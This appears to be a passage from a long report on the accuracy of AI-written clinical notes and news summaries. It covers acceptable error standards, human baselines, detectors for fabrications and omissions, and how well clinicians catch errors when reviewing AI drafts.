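Some people would reject the break-even rule for the worst harms because, if *h* is an average, one death can count the same as many minor annoyances. A risk matrix avoids this trade by treating some combinations of severity and likelihood as unacceptable, whatever it costs to prevent them. A hospital can first rule out those risks and then use the break-even rule to decide how much checking to do for the rest.

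### Comparisons with human writers

Because people disagree about how serious a harm is, many prefer a simpler standard. They may demand that a text contain no known errors, that the system make no more errors than a person, or that it make fewer.

The rule that clinicians must correct a draft before signing it is a "no known error" standard. It suits individual texts because nobody should knowingly leave a wrong dose in a record. But a note that nobody has read also contains no known error, so the standard's value depends on how well the notes are checked. Requiring no errors at all would be impractical, since nearly every note sampled in the scribe audit had an error under the lenient review standard.

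The argument for comparing AI scribes with people is that medicine already accepts human error. Liu, a physician, argues that AI scribes should meet the standard currently accepted for human clinicians rather than be perfect. To apply this standard, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians make errors in their own notes.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI notes from the scribe company Suki with physicians' notes for the same 97 visits. Two clinicians reviewed each pair without knowing which note was which. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians', so the AI notes failed the "no worse than a human" standard for hallucinations. Yet the reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough and better organised,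 and the physicians' notes more accurate and concise.

The 20% figure is a weak baseline for ordinary practice. The physicians had not attended the visits and wrote from recordings and transcripts. One physician wrote all the notes in each of the five specialties, so one careless author could have changed the result. The researchers screened 930 visits, and only 126 met their criteria, which excluded very poor audio and visits not in English. Most of the researchers worked for Suki, though the main comparison did not favour its product.

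Fox and colleagues raise the more basic objection that when a review standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the results depend as much on the standard as on the product. The comparison within the study is still useful because the reviewers applied the same standard to both sets of notes. But a hospital cannot take 20% as the human error rate and approve any scribe that has a 15% error rate in a different test.

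Human baselines for news have the same problem. In a 2005 study by the journalism researcher Scott Maier, people cited as sources by 14 US newspapers found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. This figure can't be compared directly with the 45% of AI answers that had a significant issue in the EBU study, because Maier asked people about stories in which they appeared, and they could report errors of any size. The basketball reports allow a fairer comparison because annotators used one scheme for all of them. Human writers made far fewer errors than the neural systems, though those systems are long out of date.

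People and software can also make different kinds of errors. Liu suggests that a software scribe may be more likely to invent a detail and a clinician to forget one. The notes in the Suki study fit this pattern, but Asgari and colleagues found the opposite. A scribe that made half as many errors as a clinician would still be worse if most of its errors named the wrong drug.

### What people say they would accept

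Surveys suggest that many people want AI to be more accurate than humans. Most of the evidence is about diagnoses, which are easier to mark right or wrong than clinical notes.

A radiology department in Copenhagen began using software to detect osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, and the software misclassified the first patient. The department then asked its staff what error rate they would accept from people and from AI at this task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report average answers of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Research cited in the paper found that human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of such cases, and that this software had an error rate of 13%. Human readers therefore roughly met the staff's limit for people, but the software exceeded the limit for AI despite having similar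 accuracy.

This was an informal poll of 44 people in one department, and their answers varied widely. The authors excluded one participant who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that answer would raise the average for AI to about 8.4%, still below the average for people. The authors conclude that AI need not always be held to a lower limit than people, especially if it relieves a staff shortage in low-risk work.

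*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026), a larger Swedish survey, described how accurately a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care, then asked how accurate AI should be. Of 100 patients who need emergency care, the nurse refers 84. Physicians required AI to refer 95, and the general public required all 100. Of 100 patients who do not need it, the nurse refers 66, and both groups wanted AI to refer no more than 50.

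As Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, an AI could meet the public's demand for no missed emergencies by calling everyone sick, but it would then be useless. A scribe could similarly avoid fabrications by writing almost nothing, but it would leave out a lot. An acceptable limit has to cover both kinds of error. The survey's response rates, 45% for physicians and 31% for the public, leave some doubt about how well it represents either group.

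People who want AI to match humans disagree about which humans it should match. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar studies, found that some people expected AI to work "flawlessly". Researchers were more suspicious of very high accuracy, and one said "I'm generally filled with doom" about a system that appears really good.

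In a survey described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), accuracy mattered more to patients than any other feature, and they preferred AI that performed at least as well as a specialist. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI, which suggests that patients may tolerate more errors from software if they expect a clinician to catch them.

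Clinicians who use scribes already tolerate drafts with frequent errors. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the general practitioners who used these tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Those who corrected little may have received better drafts, or may have let more errors through. These results do not conflict with the limits set by the Swedish respondents, because those limits were for decisions about patients, while the general practitioners were judging drafts they could correct.

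## Software that checks a single text

Software could help clinicians and readers of news by flagging texts, or parts of a text, that are probably wrong. Such software often compares an output with its source one claim at a time.

### Checking a note claim by claim

Take an invented consultation about a cough. The doctor prescribes 500 mg of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and an ambient scribe writes a note with the wrong dose:

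*Productive cough for four days, no fever. No known drug allergies. Start amoxicillin 250 mg three times a day for five days. Return if short of breath or no better in a week.*

A detector could check this note in four steps:

1. It splits the note into claims that are each simply true or false. The third sentence contains four of them: the drug, the dose, the frequency and the duration.
2. It searches the transcript for the passages most relevant to each claim.
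3. A language model compares each claim with those passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do not mention it.
4. The detector combines the verdicts into a decision to flag the note or let it through.

| Claim in the note | Passage in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Productive cough for four days | "Four days now, and I'm bringing up phlegm" | Supported |
| No fever | "No temperature" | Supported |
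| No known drug allergies | "Not allergic to any medicines" | Supported |
| The drug is amoxicillin | "Amoxicillin, 500 milligrams" | Supported |
| The dose is 250 mg | "Amoxicillin, 500 milligrams" | Contradicted |
| Three times a day | "Three times a day" | Supported |
| For five days | "For five days" | Supported |
| Return if short of breath | "Come back if you get breathless" | Supported |
| Return if no better in a week | "Or if it hasn't cleared in a week" | Supported |

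The transcript supports eight of the nine claims, or 89%, so a detector that flags notes with less than 80% support would miss this note. A detector that flags any contradicted claim would catch it, and could show the clinician the wrong dose next to the doctor's words.

If nobody had mentioned fever, the software would mark "no fever" as absent from the source. The scribe may have invented the claim, or the doctor may have taken the patient's temperature without saying so. The clinician would have to decide which, whereas a dose that contradicts the source only needs correcting.

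Every step can introduce mistakes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. When the detector split this summary into separate claims, it produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

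Searching can fail too. If the patient with the cough had mentioned taking 250 mg of amoxicillin last winter, and the search found only that remark, the language model might label the wrong dose as supported.

Some systems also correct the errors they find. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that rewrites each claim it judges false, checks the new version, and repeats this up to three times before it rewrites the whole answer. This saves the reader work when the system's judgments are right, but a mistaken judgment could turn a correct statement into a wrong one.

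### The same idea in 2020

Before large language models were widely available, researchers used smaller models trained only for natural language inference. Such a model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second (the second follows from the first), contradicts it, or does neither.

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied one of these models to short texts generated from data. In their example, the data contain two facts about a place called Blue Spice, that it is a pub and that it is by the river. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." They turned the facts into simple sentences and ran the model in both directions:

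| Text taken as given | Statement tested | Probability that it follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | Omission |
| The generated text | Blue Spice is in the riverside area | 0.97 | Fact is present |
| Both facts | The generated text | 0.11 | Fabrication |

On a large set of restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-written checking script about whether a text was accurate in 93.3% of cases. On more varied data, it agreed with people's ratings in only 77.5%. The researchers re-examined 100 of those disagreements and concluded that the method had been right in 42. Some of its real mistakes involved inferences that people make easily, such as calling a restaurant "cheap" when its listed price range is less than £20.

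The method could find omissions because the descriptions were meant to include every fact in the data. Dušek and Kasner warned that when a system selects which facts to report, the omission check works only if someone supplies the selected facts. Clinical notes and article summaries always involve such a selection.

Entailment models were also less successful at first on summaries of articles. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports a 2019 finding that models trained on the standard inference examples transferred poorly to that task. Most detectors today replace the small model with a large one that can process longer passages and output an explanation with its verdict, but each check costs more.

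### Checks that need no source

When a chatbot answers a news question, the source may be unclear, so some detectors work without one. They send the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, on the theory that invented details will vary more between answers than facts the model has learned.

The answers have to differ in meaning, not just in wording. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy, a method that became well known in 2024, puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then computes

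*SE* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the answers in group *i*, which the share of answers in that group can approximate. Suppose a model gives ten answers about when a museum opened. If all ten say 1974, the entropy is 0. If five say 1974, three say 1979 and two say 1982, it is about 1.03. If all ten give different years, it is about 2.30, and the detector would probably flag the answer.

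Checks based on repeated sampling miss an error when the model gives the same false answer every time. A chatbot trained before Leo XIV's election might name Francis as pope in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0, and asking it ninety more times would not help. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes this as a general limit of such checks, which suit arbitrary errors but not consistent ones.

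*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, answered each question ten times. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten versions were identical. Semantic entropy would probably miss a larger share, because it also gives a score of 0 when the versions of a false answer differ only in wording.

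Longer texts make the problem worse. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had small language models write long answers from memory and compared the first fabrication in a run with the ones that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later ones, although they outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one. Once a model has written something false, it continues confidently as if it were true. Similarly, a model that starts a clinical note with a wrong diagnosis could go on to write the same plan based on it every time.

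Researchers have responded in different ways:

- *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training the model on several differently worded answers to each question, so that it varies its answers more when it is unsure. This option is open only to someone who can retrain the model, which rules out most hospitals and newsrooms.
- *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best run scored 0.82, and semantic entropy alone scored 0.60. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5.
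- Other detectors, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys, look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. They avoid the expense of generating every answer several times, but they need access to the model's internals.

The score of 0.60 is surprisingly low, since *Self-Attention as Transport* describes semantic entropy as strong across many tasks. Its performance evidently depends on the model and the questions, so a newsroom would need to test the method on its own material before relying on a published score.

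Repeated sampling also works poorly for summaries, because two correct summaries can report different facts. When the hospital summary tool wrote a different summary on a second run, much of the variation may have been in which facts it included. A detector that treated all of that variation as a sign of error would raise many false alarms. When a source exists, checking the summary against it usually works better.

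### From basketball reports to hospital summaries

A good early test of source checking used the basketball reports described earlier. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, invited teams to find the mistakes in 30 computer-written reports, in which human annotators had already marked 622 errors. Four teams took part, and one, from Laval University, entered its software both alone and with a person who used it to review the text.

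| Entry | Share of the errors found | Share of flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, software alone | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The best automatic entry, from Charles and Pompeu Fabra universities, used rules to write true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in a report, it picked the most similar true sentences and had a language model compare the report's sentence with them. It found 78% of wrong numbers and 75% of wrong names, but only 51% of wrong words. None of the automatic entries found any of the statements that were misleading in context.

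Every automatic entry missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter classed only 27 of these as simple, such as one player's statistics appearing under another's name. Another 26 involved comparing the two teams. One report described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28", where the numbers are right but the verb is wrong. In 14 cases, the report called a player the "only other" one to reach a certain total. To check that, software has to identify who else reached the total and whom the report has already mentioned. The remaining errors involved groups of players or required data from outside the game to check.

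These entries are dated, and a current language model would easily detect the error in a claim that 28 is more than 28. But as Thomson and Reiter pointed out, when text generators stop making simple errors, the hard ones become a larger share of those that remain, so a detector's success rate can fall even though the detector has not changed.

Chung and colleagues ran the most relevant clinical test. Their detector splits a summary into short claims and the patient's record into short facts, retrieves up to 50 facts for each claim, and uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether they support it. In one summary, about a 77-year-old with an infected bile duct, it found support for 27 of 30 claims. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for the patient's breathing tube, but the nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure.

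To test the detector, three clinicians judged each of about 13,000 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, and additional clinicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed. Fox and colleagues report that the final published version agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries. In the 2025 preprint, the best agreement was 92.7% for whole sentences and 88.8% for smaller claims. At 88.8%, the detector would misjudge three or four claims in a summary of 30.

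The preprint concludes that the detector outperforms the average clinician, because clinicians agreed with one another on only 84.7% of the sentences. This comparison favors the software because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes, so a clinician would probably also agree more often with the majority than with one colleague.

High agreement can also hide missed errors. If a record supports 90% of the statements in a summary, a program that labels every statement "supported" is right 90% of the time but finds no errors. Unsupported statements are the hard cases, even for the clinicians. When at least one of them judged a small claim in a generated summary to be unsupported, their agreement fell to 34%.

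Performance also fell on summaries written by physicians. Even when "contradicted" and "not mentioned" were counted as one verdict, agreement on small claims was 79.2%. The physicians knew things from conversations and from notes that were not in the database, so true statements could appear unsupported. The same could happen when a clinician adds something from memory to a scribe's draft. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, reports that the records came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and were mostly from intensive care, so another hospital could get different results.

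Tests on news summaries have not kept up in the same way. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on the continual training of language models, still includes two older ones. In each, a model reads a news article and a summary, or one sentence of the summary, and judges whether the article supports it. The first test, from 2019, has 400 items. The second, from 2020, has 1,250 and is harder because its summaries reword the articles heavily, so matching words is little help. Both use summaries by systems from those years, so a high score would show that a model can judge the mistakes of older software, but not how many errors it would catch in a 2026 model's summaries.

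### What a note leaves out

All these checks start from the words in the output, so they have nothing to check when the output omits something. Suppose the patient with the cough had also mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner that antibiotics can interact with, and the note left it out. Once the dose was corrected, the transcript would support every claim in the note, and a claim-by-claim check would pass it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their detector does not address omissions.

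*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a language model that reads the whole transcript and the whole note can detect an omission. The test required notes with a known omission. Two public collections of consultations include notes by clinicians, but an audit of 98 of these notes using AI models found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

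The researchers therefore made their own test notes. AI models extracted a list of facts from each transcript, audited the list and used it to repair the clinician's note. The researchers then introduced one error into a copy of the repaired note. Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed inspection. The main test used 495 pairs of notes from 112 consultations. The copy had an omission in 293 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

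The researchers tested eight versions of a detector, all based on one GPT-family model. Some versions checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note was complete. Each version gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers queried it either once or eight times.

One test compared each detector's verdicts on the two versions of each note and counted how often the faulty version got the worse verdict. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The detector that scored 0.50 on omissions checked only whether the text was supported and gave a single yes-or-no answer.

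In practice, a detector is given one note and no correct version to compare it with. None of the eight was useful for finding omissions in that setting. When the researchers asked the detector for a yes-or-no answer on whether a note was complete, it flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the complete ones. When they asked for a score instead, it flagged few notes of either kind.

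Changing the instructions did not help much. One detector's instructions, taken from the researchers' own product, stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line slightly lowered the number of omissions found. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the detector also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers then tried software that automatically rewrites instructions and keeps the versions that score better, but the apparent improvements disappeared on consultations the software had not used.

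Results were somewhat better with a Gemini model. One version caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and flagged no more than 3.6% of the complete ones, but it too was far better at finding added or altered statements. This suggests that the weakness at finding omissions is general, though its size depends on the model. Part of the difference may come from extended reasoning, which the Gemini model could not run without and the GPT model did not use in this test.

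Fox and colleagues explain the weakness by noting that the model can compare a false statement in the text with the transcript, whereas the question "is anything missing?" does not direct it to anything in particular. They cite earlier research on language models outside medicine that found the same difference and attributed it to the way these models relate pieces of text to one another, since an omission leaves no text to relate.

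### One question for each expected fact

The remedy is to give the model specific facts to look for. In the warfarin example, the detector would first read only the transcript and list the important facts, including that the patient takes warfarin. It would then check whether the note records each one and report that warfarin is missing. This helps because language models are much better at checking whether a given fact is present than at noticing what has been left out.

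Fox and colleagues built a detector that extracts about 39 facts from a transcript, removes the doubtful ones and grades the rest by importance. It flags a note if any critical fact is missing. They also found that one of the automatically written instructions had the model do something similar in a single step, by listing the facts and then checking the note for each. This instruction performed poorly at first because the researchers had not allowed the model to reason. Once they did, it found omissions better than any other detector.

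| Detector | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks support and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks support and completeness, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Asks a separate question about each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The one-step detector found more omissions and cost about $0.05 a run, against $0.45 a note for the separate questions. But it returns only a score, so a clinician who learns that something may be missing still has to find out what. The separate questions identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. Both methods detected a larger share of omissions when only critical facts were counted, 39.7% with separate questions and 58.9% in one step.

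Most of the benefit came from asking about each fact separately. An ordinary detector that was given the list of facts but asked for one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. Combining the separate answers into a percentage also lost much of the benefit. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the percentage. With the same answers and the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions in one part of the test, while flagging notes below a percentage cutoff caught 7.6%.

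Even the best of these detectors missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. They did especially badly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the doctor's conclusions. Of 57 such notes, the separate questions caught none and the one-step version caught four. These notes lose less information, but someone who reads only the examination section will not see the finding.

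The separate questions are also worse than an ordinary detector at spotting false statements, because a note can contain every expected fact plus an invented one. A clinic that used them would still need to check the note's claims. The one-step version did well on both kinds of error.

The researchers then tried the detectors on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their earlier audit. Real notes leave out more than one fact, so both detection and false alarms rose sharply. The separate questions flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had confirmed no error. The one-step version flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit's strict review standard excluded. When adjusted to raise fewer alarms, the one-step version flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of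 the others. A hospital would have to make a similar adjustment using its own notes.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers selected ten of the notes on which the separate questions and an ordinary detector gave different verdicts, and a physician sided with the separate questions on all ten. The physician did not know which method had given each verdict, but was a co-author. No outside clinician confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes, and a good short note can leave some facts out. The researchers have the same commercial interest as in their audit, though they published the test notes and the instructions so that others can repeat the experiment.

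*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also checks for expected facts. It uses a jury of several language models to decide whether a clinical summary contains them, and reports that the jury can reproduce experts' judgments. The approach should suit news too. An editor could list the facts that a summary of a court case must include, such as that the defendant denies the charge. But for thousands of summaries a day, software would have to write the lists, and a list could omit the same fact as the summary.

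### Errors that match the source

Checking a text against its source can miss errors that are in the source itself. Chung and colleagues point out that their detector treats everything in a patient's record as true. Records contain misdiagnoses and outdated information that clinicians have copied from one note to the next. Even after a doctor corrects a mistake, the older notes still contain it, and the detector may retrieve one of them. It could then mark a false claim as supported, or flag a true claim that contradicts the old mistake.

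Outdated articles cause the same difficulty in news, as with the one Copilot relied on for its answer about a bird flu vaccine trial. A detector that checked dates would need a rule for how old a source can be, and that limit differs between a death toll and a biography.

A transcript can also be wrong. If speech recognition software transcribes "Cetraben" as "cetirizine", a detector that checks the note against that transcript will mark "cetirizine" as supported. A second speech recognition program could produce another transcript for comparison, but it might make the same error.

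Garbled transcripts can cause errors in the detector as well as the scribe. When Fox and colleagues first extracted facts from transcripts of recorded consultations, the lists for 19 of 57 consultations still had material problems after one round of correction. One cause was that the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. Changes to the instructions reduced the 19 to four. A detector that makes this mistake may report a fact as missing when nobody stated it.

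Statements that are literally true but misleading are also difficult to detect, because splitting a text into separate claims can remove the context that makes them misleading. From the sentence in which Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, a detector would probably extract only the true claim that he scored 15 points. The false suggestion about his team depends on the previous sentence. Annotators marked 51 such errors in 60 reports that Thomson and Reiter gave the participating teams for training, and nearly all concerned a player's role or team.

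A detector would also fail to flag a paragraph about today that used the patient's "no chest pain" from last month, because a search of the transcript would find those words. To catch the error, the detector would have to keep the date of the statement, work out which day the paragraph describes, and compare the two.

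## Human review and the errors it misses

The main argument for accepting drafts from software with known faults is that a human reviewer should catch the errors. For example, a doctor who held the consultation should recognise that a patient's "no chest pain" was about last month. Fox and colleagues note that the usual reassurance about ambient scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Newspapers similarly say that an editor answers for every story.

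A signature shows that somebody approved a text, but not how many of its errors that person caught. Researchers can test reviewers much as they test detectors, by putting known errors into some texts and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained an error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

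- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected them all. Yet 75% of the physicians said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% called them trustworthy.

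Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, several must have edited a draft and left the error in.

With only 20 physicians, the miss rate is uncertain. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. Four errors also can't represent every kind of mistake. The simulation may have made the physicians less careful, since no patient was at risk, or more careful, since they knew researchers would look at their replies. Errors in practice may also be rarer than four in 18, which would give reviewers even less reason to stay alert.

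If clinicians in the Davis pilot caught only a third of the serious errors in the scribe's notes instead of nine in ten, about 3.5% of signed notes would contain a serious error, rather than 0.5%. The catch rate for scribe notes may well be higher than a third, because the clinician heard the conversation and doesn't have to spot a missed diagnosis in someone else's reply.

A reviewer who catches only a third of errors is still worth having. By the break-even rule, if a missed serious error costs 1,000 times as much as one check, having such a reviewer check the Davis notes would prevent harm worth about 18 times the cost of the checks.

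In an earlier study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), six oncologists edited GPT-4's replies to invented messages from cancer patients and gave 156 ratings to 100 drafts. In 58% of the ratings, they considered the draft acceptable without edits. In 11 (7.1%), they thought it could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one more (0.6%), death. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates are now of historical interest.

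### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and disregard evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt any action. The physicians who sent the reply about a stomach bug made the second kind of mistake, since the draft did not prompt them to call the child in.

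Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

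Those suggestions were categories, not prose. According to the review, fluent, confident text could plausibly make the bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

Good drafts also make reviewers less watchful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. Better software can therefore weaken human review. Suppose a scribe's rate of serious errors falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its users, who now rarely see an error, catch 30% of them instead of 60%. The share of signed notes with a serious error would still fall, from 2% to 0.35%, but the hospital would be wrong to assume that its clinicians catch the same share of errors as before.

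A survey at a Romanian hospital found the same link between trust and checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 professionals who used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least once a week. On average, they said they checked 70% of outputs line by line. Almost two-thirds had seen an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of outputs, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors, which could raise their trust. The 70% figure is self-reported, and users may check less on busy days.

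People defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor can compare a dose with the prescription in seconds, but confirming that a politician said something may mean watching an entire speech.

A draft can also influence what a reviewer writes. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Like GPT-4's drafts, the edited versions contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, and less direct clinical action, such as asking the patient to come in. Chen and colleagues had not told the oncologists who wrote the drafts. In 31% of cases the oncologists thought a person had, and they changed those drafts less. They may have been less suspicious of another person's work, or the drafts that seemed human may have been better.

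*For the record*, a review of research on ambient scribes, suggests that reviewers find omissions harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to notice. But Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the test by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The comparison is tentative because the test had only four planted errors. Fox and colleagues conclude that people miss omissions too, but that the marked weakness they found in software may not apply to human reviewers. A clinician remembers the consultation and habitually asks certain questions, so can notice that an answer is missing.

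### What clinicians change, and how long they take

Scribe vendors can count every word a clinician changes, so the amount of editing is easier to study than the number of errors caught. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

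Clinicians who left notes unedited were not necessarily careless, because physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated. Heavy editing doesn't prove that someone checked the facts, either. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reorganised text. But *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which examined 200 encounters, found that clinicians changed clinical content, such as orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), more often than style (7.2%). Some of those changes corrected errors, while others added detail that a specialist wanted.

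Clinicians catch some serious mistakes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used an AI scribe in routine care. One draft gave the patient a spouse's transplant history. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about it. Several clinicians said the scribe turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Anyone who was in the room could recognise these errors, but clinicians can report in interviews only the errors that somebody noticed.

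Researchers rarely measure how long a review takes. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading all 248 of its generated notes would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. That is enough time to read a note of median length (168 words), but it leaves little time to compare the note with anything. Clinicians added a median of 50 words to these notes and deleted none. These word counts don't show whether the scribe left things out but rarely wrote anything false, or whether clinicians filled the gaps they noticed and let false statements stand.

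### The cost of correcting drafts

A thorough review can use up the time that a draft was supposed to save. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this with messages from the patient portal of a large rural health system, using data from 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Their software compares an AI draft with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message and looks for content that appears in both. It then calculates two figures:

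- Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.
- Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician would therefore have to delete 80% of the draft and add the missing 57% of their reply to get what they would have written themselves. The researchers combine the two figures into a single score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

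Competent clinicians answer the same message differently, so this low score doesn't mean most of the draft was wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24. But some differences between the AI drafts and the clinicians' replies matter for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft said the drug might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

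*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the study, says physicians may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than they would writing one themselves. The researchers did not time anyone, leaving that to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, thinks editing 75% of a message could take longer than starting from scratch, and guesses drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30%. He also says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

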